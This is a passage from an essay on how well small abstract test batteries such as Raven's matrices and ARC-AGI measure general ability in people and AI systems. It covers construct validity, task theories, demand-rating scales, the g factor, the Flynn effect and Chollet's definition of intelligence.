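The reply holds only if the questions come from a set too large to store and the system's builders can't predict which ones the judge will ask. A published collection of a few hundred puzzles meets neither condition, because it fits in a small file and the builders can read it in advance. New puzzles are better, but a system doesn't need to store every possible grid if it stores the rules that puzzle designers tend to think of. There may be only thousands of those rules, whereas a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

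Even when both conditions hold, they rule out only memorization. A program of a dozen lines can multiply any two fifty-digit numbers. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ such pairs, so a few correct answers to random questions show that the program isn't using a table, but not that it can do anything except multiply. Conversation is a special case, because the judge may raise any subject that can be put into words, and a compact program that copes with all of them must have considerable breadth. Grid puzzles also come from a huge set, but a compact program written for them may be as narrow as the one that multiplies, because the set contains only grid puzzles.

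### What produces the score, and what goes along with it

In *Construct Validity* (1983), the psychologist Susan Embretson separated two things researchers can learn about a test. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items. Researchers study it by changing one feature of the items at a time and measuring how errors and solution times change. Nomothetic span concerns how test scores correlate with other measures across a group of people.

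A measure can have span without sharing processes with the tasks it predicts. Among primary-school children, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, not because height improves vocabulary. Larger AI models trained on more data likewise tend to do better at almost everything, so puzzle scores and skill at drafting contracts can rise together even if the two have no process in common. A developer who trained a small model on puzzles alone would break the correlation. Conversely, researchers may understand well how people tap a finger as fast as they can, yet find that tapping speed predicts little else.

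Knowing how test-takers solve a task helps an evaluator judge which other tasks it will correlate with. If people solve a puzzle by holding several intermediate results in mind, their scores should correlate more with scores on other tasks that require this than with scores on tasks that don't. If a machine solves the same puzzle differently, the correlations found among people can't be used to predict what the machine can do. Construct representation depends on both the test and the kind of test-taker, so researchers have to establish it again for machines.

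### What Raven's matrices require of people

The most detailed theory of an abstract reasoning test is probably the one that Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell published in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990). They studied Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists have long used to measure general ability. Each problem shows a 3 × 3 array of figures with the last one missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing figure from eight options. Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule accounted for nearly all the problems in the advanced version:

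- Constant in a row: a feature stays the same along each row but changes from row to row.
- Pairwise progression: a quantity grows or shrinks by a regular step from one figure to the next.
- Figure addition or subtraction: the third figure is the first two laid on top of each other, or the first with the second removed.
- Distribution of three values: every row contains the same three values, such as a circle, a square and a triangle, in different orders.
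- Distribution of two values: two of the figures in a row share a value, and the remaining figure has nothing in its place.

Most of the harder problems combine several rules. Suppose every row contains a circle, a square and a triangle in some order, each figure has one more dot than the figure to its left, and the shapes are black in the top row, grey in the middle and white at the bottom. The bottom row begins with a white square holding one dot and a white triangle holding two, so the answer is a white circle with three dots. The solver has to work out which parts of the figures belong together, find a rule, keep it in mind while looking for the next, and then combine all three.

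Carpenter and colleagues recorded students' eye movements as they solved the problems and had some of them talk aloud. The students compared neighbouring figures in pairs and found the rules one at a time. To test whether this process was enough to produce the students' scores, the researchers wrote two computer programs. FAIRAVEN lacked the rule for the distribution of two values and could not organize its goals. It solved 23 of 34 problems, about as many as the median student. BETTERAVEN had the missing rule, could match figures more abstractly, and had a goal monitor that handled one subproblem at a time and recorded what remained. It solved 32, about as many as the best students.

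The pattern of errors matters more than these totals. FAIRAVEN failed mostly on the problems that students also found hardest, which combined several rules or used the rule it lacked. A program could reach 23 in many ways, but few would make it fail on the same problems as people. The researchers concluded that people's scores differ mainly because some people are better at inducing abstract relations and at managing many goals in working memory.

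If goal management helps separate high scorers from low scorers, Raven scores should correlate with performance on other tasks that require it, even tasks without patterns to discover. Carpenter and colleagues gave 45 students the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They taught the students a standard strategy, so the main difficulty was keeping track of a growing list of subgoals. Errors on this puzzle correlated 0.77 with errors on the Raven test. The researchers found this correlation by using a theory of the processes involved in the tasks, whose appearance would hardly suggest it.

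The theory has limits even for people. The researchers gave both programs the rule types and hand-coded descriptions of the figures, so the theory doesn't explain how a person sees the figures or thinks of a rule type for the first time, and much of the reasoning may happen in those steps.

The theory also gives a reason for caution when testing machines. BETTERAVEN scores as well as the best students, but it can only solve matrices. Keeping a list of goals is hard for a person but trivial for a computer, so a problem that separates students by their working memory may not separate two programs. A score of 32 out of 34 is therefore good evidence that a student can manage goals, but almost no evidence that BETTERAVEN has any general ability.

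### Describing tasks without reference to people

Researchers who want to compare machines with people, or with very different machines, have therefore looked for descriptions of tasks that don't depend on how humans solve them. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, uses letter series and calculates the difficulty of each from a variant of Kolmogorov complexity due to Leonid Levin:

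$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,[\,\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\,],$$

where p is a program that produces the series x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps that it takes. A program that runs for 1,024 steps pays ten bits on top of its length. This charge for time makes the quantity computable, unlike the complexity in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has complexity 9 on Hernández-Orallo's scale. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, interleaves one series that runs backwards with another that skips every second letter, and has complexity 12.

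Hernández-Orallo could thus set the difficulty of every item before anybody took the test. When people did take it, they succeeded less often as complexity rose, which supports the scale. But the scale is relative to what the solver already knows. Any English speaker can continue M, T, W, T, F, S with another S, although no short program produces the initials of the weekdays from scratch. Complexity also measures how hard an item is, but not what makes it hard. A program written for letter series could solve very complex items and still be useless for anything else.

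In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) argue that AI needs a theory of tasks, and they compare the field with aeronautics. An engineer who changes the wind speed or the angle of descent in a simulation knows what the change means and can interpret the aircraft's response. AI researchers have no comparable theory and mostly choose their tasks case by case. Thórisson and colleagues want a theory that would let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts, build new ones to order, and estimate the time, energy and other resources that each takes. They argue that researchers could then compare two systems even if the systems had done different tasks. They distrust a fixed battery for measuring generality because developers would build specialists for it. In a companion paper, *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger,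 Thórisson and colleagues call the search for a single test or standard battery "futile". They would rather have a theory from which evaluators can construct a suitable test for each system and purpose, including tests of how it learns and retains knowledge over time.

In 2016, Thórisson and colleagues sketched a theory of physical tasks. One of their proposals was to count all the sequences of actions open to an agent and find the fraction that solve the task, which is the chance that a random performer would succeed. If a task has three steps with ten options each, and only one option is right each time, the fraction is 1/1,000. For two such tasks in a row, it is 1/1,000,000. The measure does not depend on human psychology, but it cannot by itself connect tasks with abilities. A three-digit combination lock and a three-step proof with ten possible inferences at each step have the same fraction,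 yet a machine can open the lock by trying every number. Thórisson and colleagues wanted to add other measures, such as how much of the situation the agent can observe and how soon it gets feedback. Nobody has yet shown that such a list is enough to predict which systems will succeed.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

The largest attempt at such predictions depends on human concepts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five concern areas of knowledge, and the other two concern how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A question about a child who looks for a marble where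 she left it, unaware that somebody has moved it, may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A further rating records how hard it is to guess the answer, which people can often do with multiple-choice questions.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings averaged 0.86 on an index of agreement with the consensus of five human raters, where 0.7 usually counts as good. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each scale and level, they kept only the questions on which no other demand exceeded that level, and plotted how often each model succeeded. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

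Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the evaluators had included the level-5 questions 500 times, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not have changed. Using ability instead of an average therefore removes part of the dependence on Q, the weighted list of tasks that defines an average score. Evaluators no longer have to decide how many hard questions to include, but they still have to decide which abilities to build scales for.

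An evaluator can then compare a model's abilities with the demands of a new question. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is two levels too low, however strong its other abilities are. A small battery of puzzles cannot support this prediction, because it depends on everything the question demands.

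To measure how well the ratings predict success, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model. They report AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They tested the predictors on new questions from familiar tasks, on whole tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out. When Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Nature*, they added comparisons with simpler sets of ratings.

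| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Abilities and knowledge only | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unusualness, amount of work and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
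| The question's text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

New benchmarks matter most for claims about generality because they are the closest thing here to new kinds of task. Predictors that rely on the wording of questions do badly on them, and averaged word vectors do slightly worse than guessing. The full set of ratings does better, so the ratings capture something that carries over from one benchmark to another.

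The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, the hardest setting, this single rating reaches 0.70, against 0.75 for the full set. Most of the success there therefore comes from knowing which questions are harder, and only a little from knowing which abilities they need. Three ratings that have little to do with ability also reach 0.74 on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that current benchmarks do not measure what their designers intended.

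A good prediction from the ratings is also not quite the same as support for the theory. The statistical model is free to learn any relation between ratings and success, including one that makes no sense in terms of abilities. A more direct test uses only the gap between ability and demand. For each scale, the researchers turn the gap into a probability with the logistic function,

$$\sigma(a_i - d_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - d_i)}},$$

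and average the results, together with the chance of guessing. In the four-scale example, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary mean is 0.67, so strengths make up for the weakness. Their geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down further, is 0.52. Over the whole battery, ordinary and geometric means both gave an AUROC of about 0.74, and a compromise between them gave 0.76. The gap between ability and demand does predict success, then, but these data barely distinguish a theory on which one shortfall ruins the attempt from a theory on which other strengths can compensate.

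One minor objection is that GPT-4o, which was both the rater and one of the 15 models, may have had the most predictable results because it rated as easy whatever it could solve. Its results were still the easiest to predict when DeepSeek-V3 was the rater, and the overall figures barely changed.

Keeping only the questions on which no other demand is higher assumes that level 4 on one scale is comparable with level 4 on another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies a similar method to office work, does not make this assumption and treats a high level as high for that capability only. Another problem is that the scale for forming concepts and abstractions correlates above 0.8 with two others, so the battery contains few questions that could distinguish them.

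The battery has few questions at level 5 or above, and the researchers fitted every curve as if success fell to zero at level 20. The estimated ability of a model that still does well at level 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Placing the much stronger models of 2026 on these scales would require harder questions.

### What would count against a theory of tasks?

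Such a theory is useful only if results could contradict it. The simplest check is to list, before looking at the results, which task features should affect success and which should not. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues did this for 99 simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents have to reach a reward in a simulated arena. They expected rewards that were small, distant or behind the agent to be harder to reach, but expected no effect from the reward's colour or whether it was on the left or right.

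Across 68 agents, the results mostly agreed. A statistical model using the three relevant features and the agent's identity mispredicted 20.6% of held-out results, compared with 33.6% for a prediction from each agent's average. But one agent, Sparklemotion, was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left and poor at reaching rewards on its right. A general ability to find its way to a goal therefore doesn't explain its successes, although that explanation works for most of the others. Colour may also have mattered, since its correlation with success was −0.08, not far from the −0.13 for reward size.

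The same reasoning applies to grid puzzles. Suppose somebody claims that they measure the ability to infer a rule from a few examples, and that this ability is useful well beyond grids. A steep drop when the colours are swapped would count against the claim, and so would training that improves the puzzle score and nothing else. So would any of these results:

- Puzzles that the theory rates as equally demanding turn out to have very different success rates, and the difference persists with new puzzles of the same design.
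- A system solves hard puzzles but can't infer easy rules from examples in an invented language or an unfamiliar card game, even after the evaluator has checked that it can read the instructions and remember the examples.
- A single rating of difficulty predicts results on new kinds of task as well as the theory does.

Failure on other tasks with easy rules would be the most damaging result, because it directly challenges the inference from the puzzles to those tasks. It would also be the easiest to explain away, since the test's advocate could blame another demand of the card game, such as taking turns. Cronbach and Meehl require new data to support any theory changed to save a test, so the advocate has to rate a fresh set of tasks for turn-taking before testing the system on them, then check whether it fails on the tasks that involve turn-taking and succeeds on the rest.

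## How well do a few abstract tasks measure general ability in people?

With about a dozen short tests, which take some 90 minutes in total, a psychologist can predict fairly accurately how an adult will rank on mental tasks that the tests do not include. Psychologists could do this decades before Carpenter and colleagues worked out what Raven's matrices require of people. This is the best precedent for showing general ability with a few abstract tasks, but its success may depend partly on the test-takers being human.

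### One ability behind many tests

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in mathematics, and even in telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found that scores on almost any collection of mental tests correlate positively across a population, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50. One might have expected some negative correlations instead, since practice at arithmetic, for example, takes time away from reading.

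Spearman proposed that every test measures one general ability and something peculiar to that test:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i.$$

Here x is a person's standardized score on test i, g is the general factor and s is the part of the score specific to that test. The loading λ is the correlation between the test and g. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56. According to Gignac and Szodorai, the general factor typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variance in scores on real test batteries.

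Spearman drew a bold conclusion from this model and called it the "indifference of the indicator". If every test contains the same g, the content of the tests hardly matters. Any test will indicate a person's g as well as any other with the same loading, even if one is a silly stunt and the other a feat of logic. When a psychologist adds up several tests, the specific parts tend to cancel out. For n tests with equal loadings, the share of variance in the total that reflects g is

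$$\frac{n\lambda^2}{n\lambda^2 + 1 - \lambda^2}.$$

If g accounts for half of the variance in each test, its share of the variance in the combined score is 0.50 with one test, 0.80 with four and 0.92 with twelve. This share is the same generalizability coefficient as before, with the specific parts of the tests as the interaction between person and task. A single one of the practical tasks that Shavelson and colleagues studied typically gave a coefficient of about 0.20, so it would take about four of them to match one mental test. One likely reason is that a mental test contains many short items, so lucky and unlucky answers average out, whereas an experiment with paper towels is a single long item.

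### Three batteries and the same factor

The indifference of the indicator makes a prediction that could have failed. Psychologists who build batteries separately, with different tests and different ideas about the mind, should still end up measuring the same g. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, checked this with 436 adults aged 18 to 79. More than half were twins who had grown up apart, and most of the others were their spouses and relatives. As part of a week of psychological and medical examinations, they took 42 mental tests from three batteries:

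- The Comprehensive Ability Battery supplied 14 tests, including anagrams, spelling, proverbs and mechanical principles.
- The Hawaii Battery, with some additions, supplied 17, including Raven's matrices, rotating shapes, reading a family tree and thinking of new uses for objects.
- The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale supplied 11, including general knowledge, defining words aloud and copying designs with blocks.

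Johnson and colleagues first analysed each battery separately. They grouped tests that correlated strongly into narrower factors, such as memory or verbal ability, and extracted a general factor from the correlations among these factors. Then they fitted a single model to all three batteries and estimated the correlations between the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

The near-perfect correlations between the batteries' general factors are a real finding about people, not just a result of arithmetic. Johnson and colleagues mention a theorem, due to the statistician Samuel Wilks, that the correlation between two differently weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. That theorem doesn't explain the finding, because the three batteries contained different tests. If word tests had correlated only with word tests, and shape tests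 only with shape tests, a battery with many word tests would have produced a different general factor from one with many shape tests.

These correlations, however, are between factors, which nobody can observe directly in a person. The model estimates what the correlation would be without the specific parts or measurement error. In the example above, total scores on two separate batteries of twelve tests would correlate 0.92, totals on two batteries of four would correlate 0.80, and two single tests would correlate 0.50. Test content therefore matters a great deal when there is only one test and hardly at all in a large, mixed battery.

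A replication, *Still just 1 g* (2008), shows that the choice of tests begins to matter when a battery has only a few similar tasks. It compared the general factors from five test batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. Nearly all the correlations between these factors were 0.95 or higher. The exceptions all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four kinds of task, all similar puzzles with abstract figures. The lowest correlation between its factor and another battery's was 0.77. Performance on a few similar puzzles evidently shares something besides g, and the analysis cannot separate that from g without other kinds of tests.

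Even a perfect measure of the general factor, g, would leave out much of what people can do. Johnson and colleagues estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They found that leftover differences in memory span, speed or facility with numbers showed up again in different test batteries, so the rest isn't just noise. Two people with the same g can have quite different strengths. Still, g predicts success at school, occupation, income and even how long people live, as Gignac and Szodorai recount.

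### Is one abstract test enough?

Many psychologists have regarded Raven's matrices as the closest thing to a pure measure of g. The problems require no reading and almost no factual knowledge, so they seem ideal for testing reasoning in people of any background.

In *Raven's Is Not a Pure Measure of General Intelligence* (2015), Gilles Gignac tested how well Raven's matrices measure general intelligence, or g. Across three large samples, about 50% of the variance in Raven scores reflected g. Another 10% or so reflected a narrower factor for fluid reasoning, and about 25% was reliable but specific to the Raven test. Most of the rest was measurement error, which is the only part a longer matrix test would reduce. Johnson and colleagues had found a similar g loading of 0.67, which corresponds to 45% of the variance, using a slightly modified form of the test.

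Gignac advised researchers not to rely on Raven's alone, and suggested four varied subtests from the Wechsler scales as one alternative. They take about 14 minutes, and their combined score correlates 0.93 with g. Using these subtests instead of a single test can make a large difference when estimating an individual's g. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If g accounts for half of the variance in a test, a person who scores 130 on it has an expected g of about 121, with a 95% range from 100 to 142. If the same person scores 130 on the four subtests, the expected g is 128, with a range from 117 to 139. A small battery can therefore be good enough for many purposes if its tasks are varied.

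Being abstract doesn't make a test a better measure of g, either. In Johnson and colleagues' data, each of the three vocabulary tests had a g loading of more than 0.80, well above that of Raven's matrices. Vocabulary indicates g because people mostly learn words by working out their meaning from use, and those who reason well learn more words from similar conversation and reading. A computer with a dictionary would get full marks without any ability to reason, like the chess program in Chollet's argument. A test's high loading in people therefore doesn't carry over to machines.

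### When a whole generation scores higher

Raven's matrices also show that a test can rank people well within a group but mislead when used to compare groups. In 1987, James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, published score gains from 14 countries. Dutch conscripts tested in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher on a version of Raven's matrices than conscripts tested in 1952. If the scores meant the same in both years, the average conscript of 1952 would have ranked in the bottom tenth in 1982. Flynn did not believe this, and concluded that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

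Scores rose on other tests too, a trend that psychologists call the Flynn effect. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) puts the worldwide gains since the early twentieth century at two to four IQ points per decade. The gains were about twice as large on tests of fluid intelligence as on tests of acquired knowledge. If abstract tests were free of culture, one would expect the opposite, since a generation's schooling and habits should affect its knowledge most.

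To find out whether such a gain is a gain in ability, researchers test for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with equal ability have equal expected scores, whichever group they belong to:

$$E(X \mid \theta, \text{group}) = E(X \mid \theta),$$

where X is the score and θ the ability. Researchers can't observe θ, but they can check whether the gains on several subtests fit together. Suppose that matrices and word problems both have a loading of 0.7 on reasoning ability. If the later generation has one standard deviation more of this ability, its average should rise by 0.7 standard deviations on both. If it rises by 1.0 on matrices and 0.1 on word problems, no single increase in reasoning can account for both gains. At least one of the subtests must have become easier or harder for people of the same ability.

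In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied this method to five data sets. Three were Dutch, including 1967 and 1999 scores on the Wechsler scale for adults, and the other two came from earlier studies of the Flynn effect. They concluded that measurement invariance between generations was untenable. Some subtests favoured one generation at every level of ability.

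Fox and Mitchum (2013) propose an explanation for rising scores on Raven's matrices in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*. A puzzle adapted from theirs asks what completes "AKB is to BAK as TAT is to KK_". The answer is A, because every letter then appears twice on its side of the comparison. Nothing about the letter A suggests that it is half of a pair, so the solver has to ignore the obvious features and look for a relation that isn't visible in the symbols. Fox and Mitchum argue that people born later have learned to do this more readily, perhaps because modern life requires more abstract thinking. They compared people born around 1940 with people born around 1990 and found the expected difference on items that required more abstract relations. Invariance also failed, because among people with the same total score, those born earlier had worked out more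 of the rules than would be expected from their scores. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports a similar failure on a series completion task between two generations compared at the same age.

A Raven score can be a fair guide to who reasons best among people of one generation, even though the gap in scores between generations mostly reflects a habit of looking for abstract relations. In the same way, bathroom scales that read five kilograms too high still rank people correctly by weight, and the error appears only when somebody compares their readings with those from another set.

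Invariance does hold in some comparisons. Andrzejewski and colleagues found higher scores in Austria in 2018 than in 2011, and their invariance checks indicated a real change in performance. But an apparent fall in French scores between 1999 and 2009 came from items that worked differently in the two groups. In 2024, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues reported a decline in fluid reasoning among German students between 2012 and 2022, and their comparison satisfied invariance. Researchers therefore have to check each comparison separately.

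Inferring from equal scores that an AI model reasons as well as the average person is also a comparison between groups. Dutch conscripts in 1952 and 1982 had similar brains and spoke the same language, but a difference between their scores was still hard to interpret. A model and a person have much less in common, so it would be rash to assume invariance between them without evidence.

### Why do the tests correlate?

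Whether the human findings apply to other test-takers depends on what causes the positive correlations between test scores, known as the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which also looks for a general factor among AI models, distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of the correlations, and few people dispute that it exists. Psychological g would be a real capacity that causes them, and psychologists have argued about it since Spearman.

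The simplest theory of why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others is that there is one common cause. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. People who need less time to see which of two lines is longer tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about −0.50 according to Gignac and Szodorai, which supports the speed theory. If neural efficiency is the cause, a battery of tests measures it indirectly in people because their brains are otherwise built alike. A machine has no neurons, and a faster processor does not enable a chess program to do legal work. An evaluator would first have to find some quantity in the machine that limits its performance on all kinds of task.

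In 1916, Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed that tests can correlate without any general ability at all. Imagine that the mind consists of a great many small, independent elements, which came to be known as bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. If test i uses a fraction p of the bonds, its expected correlation with test j is

$$r_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i\, p_j}.$$

Two tests that each use half of the bonds share about half of their bonds and correlate 0.50, close to the average for real tests. Spearman's model predicts the same correlations if each test's loading is the square root of p, so correlations alone can't distinguish the two theories. Thomson's theory can also explain the result of Johnson and colleagues, because a large battery draws on nearly all the bonds. Its general factor therefore reflects a person's total stock of bonds, as does the general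 factor of any other large battery. If a machine solves a few puzzles, we learn only that it has the bonds those puzzles use, or some substitute for them. Since bonds are independent, its success is not evidence that it has the others.

Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) trace the correlations to childhood. In their mutualism model, abilities start out independent but help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for example, and following arguments teaches new words. Each ability x eventually settles at

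$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where K is the level the ability would reach without help and M is the strength of the help it gets from each other ability. Take two abilities with M = 0.3 in both directions. A child with K = 10 for both ends up at 14.3 on each. A second child with K = 13 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning ends up at 17.6 and 15.3, so the advantage in vocabulary has also improved reasoning. If the two values of K are uncorrelated and vary equally across children, the final abilities nevertheless correlate 0.55.

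On this theory, g arises because children's abilities support each other as they develop. A machine's abilities would correlate only if its training let them support each other in the same way, and training on matrix problems alone would not do this.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, explains the correlations by processes that many tests share. Mental rotation tests require spatial skills and vocabulary tests require verbal skills, but both also require attention and working memory. Abstract reasoning tests rely on these shared processes especially heavily. The theory treats them as a bottleneck, so good spatial skills can't make up for failing to keep track of the problem. This fits Spearman's observation, which Hernández-Orallo recounts, that tests correlated 0.78 on average in a group with low ability but only 0.47 in a group with normal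 ability. Weak working memory holds people back on every test, whereas people with enough working memory differ mainly in their specific skills. However, Spearman's observation is disputed, since the difference disappeared when researchers gave the abler group harder problems.

The theory suggests that a test battery is informative about a machine's breadth only if the machine has the same bottleneck as people. A program that keeps track of its goals as easily as BETTERAVEN will fail for other reasons, and a matrix test doesn't show what those reasons are.

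Psychologists have not settled which theory is right, and more than one may be partly true. McFarland's *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations* uses simulated test scores to investigate how several independent abilities could produce the manifold. The choice of theory hardly matters for ranking people, because a varied battery does that well under any of the four, but it matters a great deal for machines. The theories attribute the correlations, respectively, to people's nervous systems, the elements their minds share, how they grow up, and the limits of their attention and memory. An evaluator can't take any of these for granted in an AI system.

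### Differences between people and the workings of one person

A factor that describes how people differ from each other doesn't necessarily describe anything that happens inside one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made this point about psychological measurement in 2003, and Fox and Mitchum cite it as a warning against mistaking characteristics of populations for properties of individuals. For instance, the fastest racing drivers may have the fewest crashes because they are the most skilful, but that doesn't mean any one driver will crash less by going faster.

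Arthur Jensen, one of the strongest defenders of g, agreed that it isn't a psychological process. Gignac and Szodorai explain that a researcher could never discover g by studying only themselves, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did to discover facts about memory, because g appears only in differences between people. Abilities that everybody shares contribute nothing to it, however important they are. Nearly all adults can recognize a face, follow a conversation and remember what they did yesterday, so these abilities barely affect how g ranks them. g therefore ranks people who already share a broad set of abilities, and a test of g is poor evidence of those abilities in a system that may lack them.

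Researchers can also study whether the same person's abilities rise and fall together over time by testing people repeatedly. In an experiment described by Gignac and Szodorai, 101 people took nine tests of working memory, speed and memory for events on 100 occasions over six months. Apart from improvement with practice, people's scores on different abilities tended to rise and fall together, most clearly for the two kinds of memory. This link was weaker than the one found when comparing different people. Gignac and Szodorai take the pattern as support for a real general ability, though being tired or bored on some days would also make several scores fall at once.

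Deliberate practice can raise people's scores on a test while leaving their general ability about the same, so the scores no longer indicate that ability as they did before. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After some 250 hours of practice, one student could repeat 82, and another reached 106 after about 600 hours. Digit span correlates with many other abilities across the population, but training on digits typically improves little else, and in one experiment it didn't even improve people's memory for letters. Raven scores also rise with practice. People who take the advanced version three times, about 45 days apart, solve roughly two more of its 36 problems each time. A study of eye movements attributed most of such improvement to better test-taking strategy.

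## What does ARC-AGI measure?

Chollet compared the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) with that of Raven's matrices. But he did not think that giving machines an ordinary intelligence test would show much, because a developer who knows what kinds of questions a test contains can write a program for exactly those questions. He instead began with a theory of intelligence and designed puzzles to fit it. ARC-AGI is the leading example of a small abstract battery based on a theory, and hundreds of people and many AI systems have taken it.

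ARC-AGI has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, develops the tests, runs yearly competitions and publishes scores.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's theory separates a learner from what it has learned. When engineers train a neural network to play a video game, Chollet counts the training procedure as the intelligent system. The finished network is a "skill program", which may play very well and still be unable to learn anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner produces such programs, which depends on skill, priors, experience and generalization difficulty.

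Priors are the relevant information that a system has about a task before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning. Suppose two learners each play a hundred rounds of a game, and one understands it after ten rounds while the other needs all hundred. Chollet does not count the quick learner's last ninety rounds as experience, because they teach it nothing new.

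Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest rule that fits the examples fails on new cases. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the next number, −0.1, is also true. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get −0.1 right, though the program is longer.

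Leaving out an average over different courses of training, Chollet's definition is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\,\frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T}\right].$$

T is a task in the scope the evaluator has chosen, ω is the value the evaluator places on it, and θ is the skill level that counts as solving it. P stands for priors, E for experience and GD for generalization difficulty, each measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

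Suppose this program is 100 bits long. System A starts with 20 of the bits and gets another 30 from examples, so it has to work out the remaining 50 itself. Its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. System B's developers have built in 80 of the bits, and it gets 10 from examples, so it has to work out only 10. Its ratio is 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.11. Both systems solve the task, but A counts as nine times as intelligent on it.

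Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't determine which tasks a test should include, because the evaluator supplies the scope and the values. Chollet accepts this, since he holds that intelligence is always relative to a scope. He chooses tasks that matter to humans, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible system. But both approaches are hard to apply in practice, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task.

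### How the puzzles follow from the theory

As nobody can calculate priors, experience or generalization difficulty for a real system, Chollet tried to control them through the design of the puzzles.

To control for prior knowledge, François Chollet restricted the puzzles to what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. It includes the expectations that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, the ability to count and compare small quantities, and basic geometry, such as symmetry and whether one shape is inside another. The puzzles therefore contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things, and no quantities above about ten.

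ARC-AGI-1 controls for a system's experience by giving only 3.3 examples per puzzle on average. People wrote most of the puzzles by hand, because if a program had generated them, a developer could reverse-engineer it and produce unlimited practice material. The test makes generalization difficult by giving every puzzle its own rule and keeping some puzzles secret, so that neither a system nor its developer should have seen them before.

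In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, each example pairs an input grid with an output grid. The inputs contain coloured rectangles with holes and other shapes with holes, and in the outputs these other shapes have changed colour. The solver has to work out what determines the new colours. A solver might guess that they depend on a shape's size, then find an example that contradicts the guess. The correct rule is that each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver then has to apply this rule to a new input and draw the complete output with every cell correct.

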